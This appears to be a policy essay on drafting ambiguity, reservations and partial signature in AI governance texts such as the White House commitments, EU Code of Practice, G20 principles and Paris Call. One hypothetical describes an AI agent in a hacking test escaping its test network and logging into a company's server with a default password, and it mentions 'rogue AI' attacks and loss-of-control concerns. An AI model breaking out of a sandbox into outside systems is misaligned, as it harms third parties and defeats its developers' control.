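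An ambiguous phrase has two definite readings. The White House accord commits companies to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ...". If "in unintended ways" applies only to "access", the models must never hack anything. If it applies to "hack" as well, the accord allows a company to use a model for intentional hacking, for example to test a client's defences. Both readings are fairly precise, so better measurements wouldn't help to choose between them.

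Parties can also leave a question open by not mentioning it, even when they know it is important. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which ministers from the G20 countries adopted in September, set out 24 aims for government policy on AI and other new technologies. None concerns whether a country should create a new AI regulator, although the American hosts had raised that question just before the meeting.

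### Constructive ambiguity

Diplomats call it constructive ambiguity when negotiators leave wording open so that parties with different readings can all accept it. The best-known example is UN Security Council Resolution 242, which the Council adopted unanimously in November 1967, after the Six-Day War. The English text called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel argued that the missing "the" allowed it to keep some of the land. Arab governments argued that Israel had to leave all of it, and the French text, which has "des territoires", helped their case.

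The parties were still arguing about that word decades later. Yet the resolution became a basis for Israel's peace treaties with Egypt and Jordan, and the Council might have adopted nothing in 1967 if it had insisted on settling the point.

Ambiguity is most useful to negotiators who have to answer to supporters at home, because each can claim to have won. A vague standard gives them a weaker claim to victory, but each keeps a chance of persuading the interpreter later, and the standard can adapt as technology changes. Leaving an issue out of the text means nobody has to admit they disagreed, and it usually favours whoever was already free to act. A G20 country that wants an AI regulator doesn't need permission to create one, so silence is nearly as good for it as a clause in its favour.

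Ambiguity is constructive only if the parties know about it. In an 1864 English case, a buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships of that name were sailing, one in October and one in December, and the buyer and seller meant different ones. The court let the buyer refuse the cotton.

### Bargaining now or arguing later

Economists call an agreement incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties must do in every situation. Every real agreement is incomplete, because people can't foresee everything, bargaining takes time, and some facts are impossible to prove to a court. Drafters can still choose how much to leave open. As a rough guide, they save money by leaving a term open if:

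cost of settling it now > expected number of disputes × cost of each dispute

Suppose a committee would spend $600,000 worth of staff time on defining "serious incident". If there is a 5% chance of a single dispute costing $2 million, the expected cost of leaving the term open is $100,000, and the committee should move on. But if 20 developers each face the question twice a year, and 5% of those occasions lead to a dispute, the cost is much higher:

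20 × 2 × 0.05 × $2 million = $4 million a year

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that a precise rule takes more work to write than a vague standard but less to apply, so it is worth writing when the same situation comes up often. A court can reduce the work of applying a vague standard, because one decision can settle many similar cases. Companies that have signed a voluntary accord with no judge to interpret it may have to work out its meaning again each time.

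The formula doesn't account for who bears the losses. A large developer with many lawyers may prefer a dispute later to a clear duty now, and the public may suffer if whoever interprets the wording gets it wrong.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart showed in 1986 that ownership matters because the owner of an asset generally decides whatever the contract leaves open. With AI, the owner is normally the developer, which controls the model, the computers and the logs. A regulator that can't get its preferred definition into the text should therefore try to get the right to interpret the vague wording.

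Parties may also leave out a useful clause because asking for it would reveal something about them, as Kathryn Spier showed in *Incomplete Contracts and Signalling* (1992). For example, a developer that requests an exemption for accidental break-ins suggests that it expects some.

### Evidence from treaties and contracts

Researchers struggle to tell whether vague clauses work worse than firm ones, because negotiators tend to save vague wording for controversial subjects. If governments ignore a vague clause, the reason may be the subject rather than the wording. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, avoided much of this problem by studying an agreement that governments had almost no chance to weaken.

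The agreement was the Paris Principles of 1991, a non-binding UN text on how countries should design national human rights institutions. These are independent public bodies that typically hear complaints and may comment on new laws. A handful of people who didn't represent states settled the wording in three days, with little information. The safeguards they worded firmly had been about as common before the meeting as those they worded flexibly, and were about as controversial during it.

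Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards the institutions had in 107 countries. Some safeguards had firm wording in the Principles, some had flexible wording, and some were missing. Institutions set up after 1991 were much more likely to have the safeguards with firm wording. Safeguards with flexible wording did no better than those left out.

A comparison with older institutions gave a more worrying but more tentative result, because the countries may have differed in other ways. Among authoritarian states, the safeguards with flexible wording became rarer after 1991. In their case studies, Linos and Pegram found politicians citing the flexible wording to justify excluding safeguards that were common in their region. Linos has since warned of a similar risk in climate policy, where states agreed to plan for adaptation "as appropriate" and may focus on their firmer duties to cut emissions.

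These findings suggest that a weak clause may be no better than none. But Linos and Pegram counted a clause as flexible if it was vague, optional or conditional, so they can't tell how much of the effect comes from vagueness alone. They also measured what governments wrote into their institutions' rules, not how well the institutions worked. AI companies might behave differently from authoritarian governments, though both have reason to focus on what outsiders can easily check.

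Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that attempts to remove ambiguity can make international law harder to apply to new inventions. He distinguishes open wording that adapts to such inventions from open wording that causes disputes. To study the difference, he had participants write and defend professional legal opinions, which totaled 280,000 words and took 10,000 hours. He also examined two historical cases involving chemical weapons.

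One of those cases is novichok, a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Governments didn't add novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of chemicals for inspectors to monitor until 2019. But novichok weapons were already illegal, because the convention also bans any toxic chemical that a state holds for a purpose it doesn't allow. That wording is fairly definite about the purpose without specifying the substance. Ana, Ben and Carla would find it hard to copy, because they don't share a purpose.

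An ambiguous phrase can survive in contracts for a long time. Many governments promise in their bonds that the debt will rank *pari passu*, or "on equal footing", with their other debts. This may mean only that no other lender gets a higher legal rank, or it may mean that a government that pays one lender must pay all the others in proportion. In 2000, a Brussels court adopted the second reading in a case against Peru, surprising many of the lawyers who wrote such bonds.

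Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott reviewed more than a thousand government bond contracts and interviewed hundreds of practitioners for *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2013). They found that law firms had barely tried to clarify the clause after the Peruvian case. In 2012, an American appeals court read it in much the same way against Argentina, and the ruling helped push the country into default two years later. People who leave a term open and promise to fix it later may never do so.

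Open terms can also damage the relationship between the parties. For *Contracts as Reference Points* (2011), Ernst Fehr, Oliver Hart and Christian Zehnder ran laboratory markets in which some contracts fixed a price and others left it open within a range. Sellers with flexible contracts were much more likely to reduce quality, probably because they had hoped for a better price than they got. Similarly, a company that accepts a vague safety duty expecting a mild interpretation might do only the minimum if the interpretation turns out to be strict.

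### How an interpreter fills a gap

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the standard method for interpreting treaties between states. Under Article 31, interpreters start with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble and any annexes. Interpreters must also consider what the parties have later agreed about the treaty and how they have applied it.

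Article 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets interpreters use the negotiating records to confirm their reading of a treaty. If the meaning is still ambiguous or obscure, or the result would be plainly absurd, they may use the records to determine what the treaty means. The Convention doesn't apply to technical standards or company pledges, but someone trying to interpret one fairly would probably take similar steps.

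The EU's Court of Justice also considers wording, context and purpose, and it often looks for the purpose in the recitals. Recitals can't override an article, but they can be very influential when the articles don't address a question. For example, an EU regulation gave airline passengers a right to compensation for cancelled flights but not for delayed ones. In *Sturgeon* (2009), the Court noted that a recital on extraordinary circumstances mentioned long delays. It also reasoned that passengers who lose three hours suffer much the same harm whether their flight is delayed or cancelled, so it gave those who arrive at least three hours late the same right to compensation.

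This method depends on finding a purpose, which is exactly what parties with different reasons may have left out. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla adopt this rule:

> The developer shall report any serious incident in which a model accesses an outside system without permission.

During a hacking test, an AI agent finds a gap in the test network and logs into a small company's server with a factory-set password. It reads a list of file names and leaves without copying or changing anything. The developer doesn't plan to sell this version of the model. Was the incident serious?

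The ordinary meaning of "serious" doesn't settle the question, and the rest of the rule gives little help, so the interpreter has to ask what the reports are for.

| Fact | If the purpose is security | If the purpose is customer trust |
|---|---|---|
| The agent got out of the test network | Other models could use the same gap | Customers don't use the test network |
| It did no damage | Luck, or a feature of this test | No customer lost anything |
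| The model isn't for sale | Irrelevant, since the server was still exposed | No buyer needs a warning |
| Answer | Serious, so report it | Not serious, so no report |

Ben would report the incident and Carla wouldn't. Ana would side with Ben because the agent went somewhere its developer hadn't meant it to go.

Customer trust could also support a different answer from Carla's. If buyers would be furious to learn of the break-in from a newspaper, the developer should report it to keep their trust. So even a text that named customer trust as its purpose might leave the interpreter with two answers. A text that listed both security and trust would let each side quote the reason it preferred.

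Drafting records might help more. If an early draft used "harmful incident" and the committee replaced "harmful" with "serious", an interpreter could infer that an incident can be serious without causing harm. But this works only if somebody kept the drafts, and a mediator who changes the wording after private talks may leave no useful record.

### Who decides

The same harmless break-in would reach different people depending on the legal form of the rule.

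| Kind of text | Who reads it first | Who can overrule that reading |
|---|---|---|
| Statute, such as California's SB 53 | The developer, when it decides whether to report | The state's attorney general can sue, and a court decides |
| The EU's Code of Practice | The signatory | The AI Office can find that the company has breached the AI Act, and the EU courts can review its decision |
| Voluntary accord, such as the White House accord | Each company | Nobody with formal authority over the text |

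In every row, the developer is the first to interpret the wording, because others may not know that anything happened. Under a statute, the developer risks a penalty if a court later disagrees with its interpretation. Under the Code, the dispute shifts from the Code's wording to the Act's. Ben would have to convince the AI Office that a failure to report breached the legal duty on serious incidents, whatever the Code's chairs had meant.

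Under the White House accord, six companies with six auditors could end up with six meanings of "unintended". The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, so it might still be able to act against a company that claims to follow the accord while ignoring it. Vaguer promises would make it harder to prove that such a claim was false.

Coalitions can appoint an interpreter without giving it power to punish. In accounting, companies and auditors can send questions about the international standards to an interpretations committee, which publishes its answers. Signatories to an AI accord could set up a similar committee and agree to accept its answers as the shared meaning. They would have to agree on who sits on it, but they could do that before anyone knew which company would need the first answer.

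### Did companies keep their vaguer promises less often?

The 2023 White House commitments are a good case for studying how vague wording affects AI companies. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. They made eight promises, including to test models, protect model weights and publish information about risks.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

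If vague wording had made companies less likely to keep their promises, the vague indicators should have lower scores. Some of the highest and lowest scores are below, with a rough judgement of how definite each promise is.

| Promise | Wording | Companies that got the point |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | Fairly definite | 16 of 16 |
| Report unsuitable uses | Fairly definite | 15 of 16 |
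| Share information with governments | Fairly definite | 2 of 16 |
| Have a programme to detect insider threats | Definite | 1 of 16 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Vague | 2 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand AI | Vague | 0 of 16 |

Companies did badly on the vague promises, but also on two of the more definite ones. What sets the top two apart may be that companies like to advertise their models' abilities and to warn customers against misuse. Protecting model weights was the worst commitment overall, with an average of about 17%, though a company may have good security and not want to describe it. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9% for this commitment, which doesn't fit the company scores they list.)

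The scoring rules also complicate the comparison, because they can make a vague promise easier to score well on. For the vaguest promises, Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other behaviour conflicted with the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

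A definite promise may also be irrelevant to the company that made it. The highest-scoring commitment, at 92%, was about marking AI-generated sound and images, and many companies got full marks because they made no models that generate either.

There is better evidence that vague promises are harder to score. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%) before discussing the rest. If both gave points at about the final rate, kappa was roughly 0.51. Scorers for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has narrower questions, agreed about 85% of the time. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a main source of their disagreements, along with uneven detail in companies' documents.

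In an earlier check for MIT Technology Review in 2024, Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information, and Wang and colleagues say their results largely agree with hers. Neither Heikkilä nor Wang's team looked inside the companies, so they could not tell a broken promise from one that a company kept without publishing evidence.

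In one of the commitments from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, a promise that is much easier to check. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of them had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories it names. Because the wording was clear, anyone could see this without a scoring guide, but the clear wording did not get those eight companies to publish.

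The same text also has a vaguer duty, to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. A company that never assessed its models during training could say that doing so hadn't been appropriate. Critics can't easily say it broke its word, so simply counting broken promises will tend to make vague commitments look better than they are.

Vague commitments are harder to score, but nobody yet knows whether companies keep them less often. To find out, researchers would need to have people rate how vague each commitment is before seeing the results, and researchers would then need to inspect what the companies did. They would also have to compare commitments that are about equally burdensome to keep.

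### What the whole G20 could sign

The Carolina Principles have far broader support than most texts on AI. Business Standard reported that all G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the non-binding principles at a meeting in North Carolina on 2 September 2026. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said getting everyone to agree had taken an "enormous amount of work".

The Americans had wanted more from the G20 meeting. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that a White House official planned to press other members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety, and the EU already had its AI Act and AI Office.

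The result contains no such request. Its closest aim is to apply existing sector rules to new technologies "where appropriate", and another is to limit new rules to gaps in existing ones. A government that saw a gap could create a regulator to fill it. The G20 ministers' accompanying statement has no clause against new regulators either. Both texts call on members to develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty.

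Even so, within hours Business Standard's report described the principles as calling on countries to avoid new regulatory bodies, which interpreted the text's silence in line with the host's position. That may reflect how American officials presented the principles, or the proposal those officials had started with.

All 24 aims begin with "We aim to", and four contain "where appropriate". IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, said the principles could fit any legal system. That is a fair description, and it explains why China, Russia, the United States and the EU could all sign. The EU can say its AI Act fills gaps in older laws, while Washington can cite the same aim against passing a similar law.

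The principles have some content. One aim is to consider what people lose when a new technology arrives late or not at all, and an outsider could check whether a regulator does this. The aims also favour one side of the argument. They don't include government requirements for safety tests, incident reports or limits on dangerous models, so a minister who wants to block such a rule will find more to quote than one who wants to pass it.

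By comparison, only six governments at first backed the Paris Call, which set firmer duties on shutdown and independent evaluation. But a broad agreement that requires little may be a good start. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised little more than "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer. Two years later, many of them agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main chemicals responsible. The evidence of damage had become much stronger, and the convention had given them a procedure for adding protocols. The Carolina Principles have no comparable procedure, though the G20 meets every year.

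Thin agreements can also take the place of stronger ones. *Deflective Cooperation*, a study of Cold War arms control, argues that governments create face-saving institutions when they are under pressure to cooperate but disagree about whether they should. It is too early to tell which description fits the G20. After the meeting, Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission said that recent attacks by rogue AI models would require governments to coordinate closely, which the principles barely address. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) instead praises flexible policies that promote innovation.

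The ministers sent the principles to their leaders for adoption. Negotiators discussed a draft leaders' declaration in Washington in the autumn, according to Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026). The leaders do not meet until 14–15 December in Miami (Qazinform's *U.S. puts economic growth at center of G20 talks* (2026)), so as of early December they had neither adopted nor changed the principles. If the hosts try again to add a sentence against new AI regulators, Canada and the EU will have to accept it or object, and the G20 may lose its unanimity.

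## Abstaining, reserving and signing in part

The G20 accommodated a lone objector at its Osaka summit in June 2019. Most of the leaders wanted to support the Paris climate agreement, which the United States had decided to leave, so their declaration gave the two positions separate paragraphs. The countries that backed the agreement repeated their commitment to it in one paragraph, and the United States said in the other that it was withdrawing because the agreement disadvantaged American workers and taxpayers. All the leaders adopted the declaration.

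Parties have several ways to disagree without blocking a text, and these differ mainly in how much of the common duty survives. Suppose some governments negotiate a treaty that makes developers have each model tested before release, publish the results and report serious incidents. A government that dislikes part of it has these options:

| Device | Example | What the government still has to do |
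|---|---|---|
| Recorded explanation | "We support outside testing because it helps to stop hackers." | Everything |
| Interpretative declaration | "We understand 'release' to mean sale to the public." | Everything, though perhaps on its own reading |
| Abstention | It votes neither for nor against. | Everything, if majority decisions bind all members; nothing, if each member decides afterwards whether to accept the text |
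| Reservation | "We do not accept the duty to publish results." | Everything except the reserved part |
| Signing some chapters | It signs the chapter on testing but not the one on incidents. | Only what is in the signed chapter |
| Refusal | It doesn't sign. | Nothing under this text |

Abstention is hard to classify because its effect depends on the institution. A member of the UN Security Council that abstains on a binding resolution still has to obey it, whereas in many standards bodies a member that abstains can ignore the result.

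### Explanations and declarations

A signatory can explain its concerns about a standard without weakening its commitments to the other parties. When Google agreed to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote that the company was worried the AI Act and the Code would slow AI development in Europe and might expose trade secrets. Google took on the same commitments as companies that signed without complaint.

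The International AI Safety Report records disagreement among experts in the text itself. About 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, summarise what researchers know about the risks of general-purpose AI. The January 2025 edition described broad agreement that existing systems couldn't yet escape human control, but experts disagreed about whether systems might do so within several years. Some thought it implausible, some likely, and some fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

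A report that attributes views to "some" experts can show a government where the science is settled, but not how many experts hold each view, since "some" could mean three people or fifty. The International Accounting Standards Board is more open, because it names the members who vote against a standard. Recording several views works better for evidence than for duties, because a developer that reads "some members think a test is necessary" still doesn't know whether it has to run the test.

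An interpretative declaration is riskier for the other parties because it can affect what somebody has to do. If a treaty requires a test "before release", a government may declare that the requirement does not cover models a developer uses only internally, which is one fair reading of the phrase. But if the treaty requires the test "before release or internal use", the same declaration removes part of the duty, which makes it a reservation. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a reservation by its intended effect, "however phrased or named".

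Switzerland attached what it called an interpretative declaration to the European Convention on Human Rights, limiting the right to have a court decide certain cases. In *Belilos* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights treated the declaration as a reservation, found it invalid and held Switzerland to the whole of the article containing that right.

### The Codex rule on abstaining

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies set up to write international food standards, has a written rule for members who agree about safety but not about other matters. It is the last of four principles in Codex Alimentarius' *Statements of Principle Concerning the Role of Science*:

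1. Codex bases its texts on sound science and a thorough review of the relevant information, so that its standards assure the quality and safety of food.
2. When it decides on a standard it also considers, where appropriate, other legitimate factors that bear on consumers' health and fair trade in food.
3. Food labelling plays an important part in both of these aims.
4. If members agree on how much protection public health needs but differ about "other considerations", they may abstain from accepting the standard "without necessarily preventing the decision by Codex".

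The accompanying criteria narrow the second principle. Codex considers only factors that countries can accept worldwide, or across a region if the standard is regional, and it asks for figures to support economic concerns. A country that objects to a farming method for cultural reasons will therefore struggle to get those reasons reflected in a standard and will have to rely on the fourth principle.

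This rule is for Codex members who share a reason, public health, but disagree about whether to have the standard. Ana, Ben and Carla are in almost the reverse situation, because they agree on a requirement without sharing a reason for it.

In July 2012, Codex voted 69 to 67, with seven abstentions, to approve limits on residues in meat of ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The fourth principle helped little, because the opponents also disputed the safety evidence. The EU's food safety authority had criticised a key study for testing only six people, and China worried about residues in lungs and other organs that many Chinese people eat.

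Leprêtre (2024) reports that at the 2023 meeting in Rome, members agreed almost unanimously that the scientific assessment of zilpaterol, a growth promoter for cattle, was sound, though Thailand and others thought it covered too few organs. The EU, China, Norway and others still opposed the proposed limits. Some delegations reminded them that they could abstain from acceptance, but the opponents preferred to vote. The limits went to the final stage by 86 votes to 51 and passed by 88 to 49, with 11 abstentions each time.

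Codex needed only a simple majority. Under the ISO rules for an enquiry draft, the same final vote would have failed on both counts, if all the voters had been participating members:

In favour: 88 / 137 = 64.2%, below the required 66.7%

Against: 49 / 137 = 35.8%, above the permitted 25%

Britain had tried to avoid a vote by proposing a last-minute footnote, supported by China, that would have allowed trade in meat produced with zilpaterol only where the countries concerned agreed. Some members thought this might produce a consensus or let more countries abstain from acceptance. Others feared it would create "second class standards", and some thought it unnecessary because Codex standards are voluntary.

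The supporters also had different reasons. Some developing countries that ban zilpaterol wanted a limit so that they could check imported meat, while others that ban it saw a chance to use the drug on their own farms.

Opponents of a Codex standard had good reason to vote against it instead of just abstaining from acceptance, because abstaining would not have protected them from its legal effects. Under World Trade Organization rules, a food safety measure that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed lawful, while a country with a stricter measure may have to justify it scientifically. In 1995 Codex approved limits for several growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. The United States and Canada then challenged the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef, and the EU lost in 1998 because it hadn't based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. The United States then imposed tariffs on more than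 $100 million of European goods a year.

"Abstaining from acceptance" is also an odd phrase now, because Codex abolished its formal procedure for accepting standards in 2005. A member now abstains mainly by leaving its own law unchanged.

Codex had been drafting guidance, including a decision tree, on how to apply the four principles. At the meeting that adopted the zilpaterol limits, it paused this work until the chairs of the Commission and its committees had gained more experience, and it set no date for resuming. The principles stayed in force, but each chair has to judge whether an objection is about health or something else. Thailand objected on health grounds, so its opponents could have argued that the fourth principle didn't cover the objection.

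Drafters of AI safety standards could copy the principle, but abstaining will have little effect if other institutions rely on the standard. Insurers and foreign customers might still require a developer to meet a testing standard from which its government abstained.

### Reservations and the Council of Europe's choice

Under the Vienna Convention, a state can attach a reservation to a treaty when it signs or ratifies, unless the treaty forbids the reservation or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other states can object, and those that don't object within 12 months normally count as having accepted it. The reservation changes the duties that the reserving state and each accepting state owe each other, but not the duties that the other states owe one another.

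If *k* of *n* parties make the same reservation, the full duty survives between this many pairs:

(*n* − *k*)(*n* − *k* − 1) / 2

Ten governments form 45 pairs. If three of them make a reservation about sharing incident reports, the full duty still applies between the governments in only 21 of those pairs.

Reciprocity discourages reservations about sharing reports, because a government that won't share its own can't demand anyone else's. It does much less to discourage reservations about outside testing. If one government exempts its developers from outside tests, its neighbours gain nothing by exempting theirs, since their own people would face the danger.

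The compatibility rule is also hard to apply when the parties have left their reasons out of the treaty. Suppose a government makes a reservation excluding models that developers use only internally. The exclusion may defeat the treaty's purpose if that purpose is to prevent loss of control, but it hardly matters if the purpose is to reassure customers. Drafters who can't agree on a purpose should list the clauses that allow reservations, so that nobody has to apply the rule.

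The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. During the negotiations, the United States reportedly wanted the convention to cover private companies only in countries that opted in, while the European Commission wanted them covered from the start.

Under the compromise, every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party must still address the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to those companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it will do. The convention allows no reservations except one for federal states.

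The United States, Britain and the EU all signed on the first day, although signing alone did not make them parties. The arrangement is better than an ordinary reservation in one respect, because no party can exclude private companies altogether and each must say publicly what it will do. But "appropriate measures" is vague, so one country could pass a law with fines, another could publish guidance, and both could claim to comply. A company operating in both countries would then have quite different duties under the same convention.

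### Signing one chapter of the EU Code

Companies can sign some of the three chapters of the EU's Code of Practice without signing the others. In July 2025, xAI said that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety chapter. It called other parts of the AI Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and said the copyright provisions went too far. Meta signed none of the chapters. Meta's Joel Kaplan wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act.

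| Choice | Companies | How they show compliance with the Act |
|---|---|---|
| All chapters | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others | By following the Code |
| Safety and security only | xAI | By following the Code on safety, and by other means on transparency and copyright |
| None | Meta | By other means throughout |

All these companies have the same legal duties for the same kind of model. Their choice about signing the Code affects how they prove compliance, but refusing to sign doesn't remove those duties. The European Commission expects companies outside the Code to report the measures they have taken and explain why these are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. Meta, which refused to sign, may therefore still have to compare its measures with the Code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will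 know less about how the company works.

The Commission promises signatories that it will focus on whether they follow the Code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that signatories could expect smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation is exaggerated, since Meta declined to sign and still sells its products in Europe. But greater rewards for signing make a signature weaker evidence that a company agrees with the text.

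These differences have mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over model providers, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains that one set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received the safety questions, so outsiders can't yet check whether signatories get easier treatment.

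Signatories also help interpret the Code. They meet the AI Office in a taskforce, which discussed how to monitor models after release at its fourth meeting in July 2026. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reports that the Office also restricted the argument that a model adds little to existing risks. Companies may use it only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Meta has no seat as a signatory in these meetings, but the Office might well apply similar reasoning when judging Meta's compliance with the Act.

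The membership has changed since the Code came out. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, plus xAI for the safety chapter only. Meta was still absent, as were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. An earlier copy of the list included Accexible, which is missing from the later one. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the Commission warns that some names take a while to appear, so a missing name doesn't prove that a company has left.

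### Attending without signing

At the AI Action Summit of February 2025, 58 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons.

The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Vice President JD Vance told the summit that governments should put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that he also criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" and warned against cooperating with China.

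Britain wanted more on governance and national security. According to eWeek, the minister Alex Norris denied that the government had refused to sign in order to side with Washington. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill quote Britain's position that it would sign only what served the national interest.

The French hosts could have tried to satisfy Washington by deleting the references to inclusivity and the environment that it reportedly disliked, but to satisfy Britain they would have had to add text. A reservation would not have helped Britain, because a party can use one to remove a duty but not to create one. Britain could have signed and recorded its regret about what was missing. Instead it declined to sign, and readers couldn't tell from the list of signatories that its reasons differed from Vance's. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said the refusal risked undercutting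 Britain's credibility on AI safety.

The Paris Call of November 2026 also had participants who didn't sign. Stanciuc reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. BetaKit lists the United States, China, Google and Meta among those that had not signed, but gives no reasons.

Japan's prime minister, Takaichi, joined the meeting online and named loss of control and cyberattacks as security problems that cross borders, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). She said Japan shared the goal of making frontier AI safe but wanted room for different approaches. The next day her chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said Japan was still considering its response and that nobody should prejudge a particular approach at this stage. Takaichi had described the danger more specifically than the Call's preamble does. Japan apparently agreed with much of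 the reasoning but hesitated over the commitments.

It is unclear whether Britain endorsed the Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's copy lists six governments, not including Britain, and describes the text as still open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' copy, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. Japan's own account contradicts that list, so the British entry may also be wrong. According to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), Andy Burnham thanked Macron for advancing cooperation on AI, but this doesn't settle the question.

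In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham also promised to use Britain's G20 presidency next year to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. Under these, people could step in when AI goes wrong, developers would report incidents quickly, independent experts would check how developers manage risks, and the public could be confident that AI was a force for good. The first three overlap heavily with the Paris Call, so if Britain did stay out of it, it probably wasn't because it objected to the main requirements. It might have wanted different wording, or to be the host.

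### What extra members are worth

A text that lets parties opt out of some duties may attract more of them. A crude way to compare it with a stricter text is to multiply the number of parties by the average number of duties each accepts. Suppose a strict text has ten duties and six governments adopt all of them:

6 × 10 = 60

If a flexible version attracts twelve governments that each keep seven duties, the total number of duties accepted rises to 84. But if the original six also start opting out of duties, and the average falls to four, the total drops to 48. Doubling the membership raises the total only if the average party keeps more than half of the duties.

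This sum wrongly treats all parties and duties as equal. A testing duty matters most in the few countries where developers train frontier models. If those countries opted out and fifty others kept the duty, the total would be high, but hardly any frontier models would be tested. Drafters should therefore count the developers each duty covers before counting signatures.

Parties can also opt out in good faith. The political scientist Eric Neumayer found in 2007 that liberal democracies attach more reservations to human rights treaties than other countries do. They probably expect to have to keep their promises, so they read the text closely and exclude what they can't deliver. A government that accepts every clause without comment may intend to ignore several of them. The same could be true of companies, and Google's complaints about the Code are consistent with a close reading of it.

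Drafters can also set different duties for different countries. The Montreal Protocol forbids reservations, yet every member of the UN eventually joined it. Its negotiators gave developing countries ten extra years to meet the main targets, and the parties later set up a fund to help them pay for compliance. An AI treaty could give countries without frontier developers lighter duties, such as sharing incident reports, and keep the testing duty the same for all countries that have them.

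Reservations would still be useful for clauses that can vary without undermining the rest. In the treaty on testing, a government could safely exclude the duty to publish results if its security agencies feared that publication would help hackers, because the test would still take place. Carla would lose a score she could show to buyers, but she might prefer that to having the government outside the treaty. If the government wanted to exclude the test itself, the others should probably refuse, since it would be joining in name only.

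Somebody also has to record who accepted what. Treaties normally have a depositary, such as the UN Secretary-General, who receives each signature, declaration and reservation and informs the other parties. The Paris Call needs something similar, even if it is only a single official list that shows whether Britain and Japan have joined.

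## Keeping the text in force when reasons change

A list of signatories can go out of date quickly, because parties may lose their reasons for accepting a requirement after they sign it. Suppose three developers have agreed to let an independent party test each of their models, which costs each company $2 million a year. One company thinks the tests are worth $20 million a year as protection against losing control of AI. Another values them at $8 million for protection against hackers, and the third at $3 million for buyers' trust. A company leaves when the tests cost more than it thinks they are worth.

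| Change | Ana's company | Ben's company | Carla's company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: better software security cuts the value of protection against hackers to $1 million | Stays | Leaves | Stays |
| Leadership: a new chief executive at Ana's company thinks runaway AI is science fiction and values protection against it at zero | Leaves | Stays | Stays |
| Cost: the tests now cost $10 million a year | Stays | Leaves | Leaves |

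Leaving can have a price too, so a party stays if:

value of its reason + cost of leaving ≥ cost of complying

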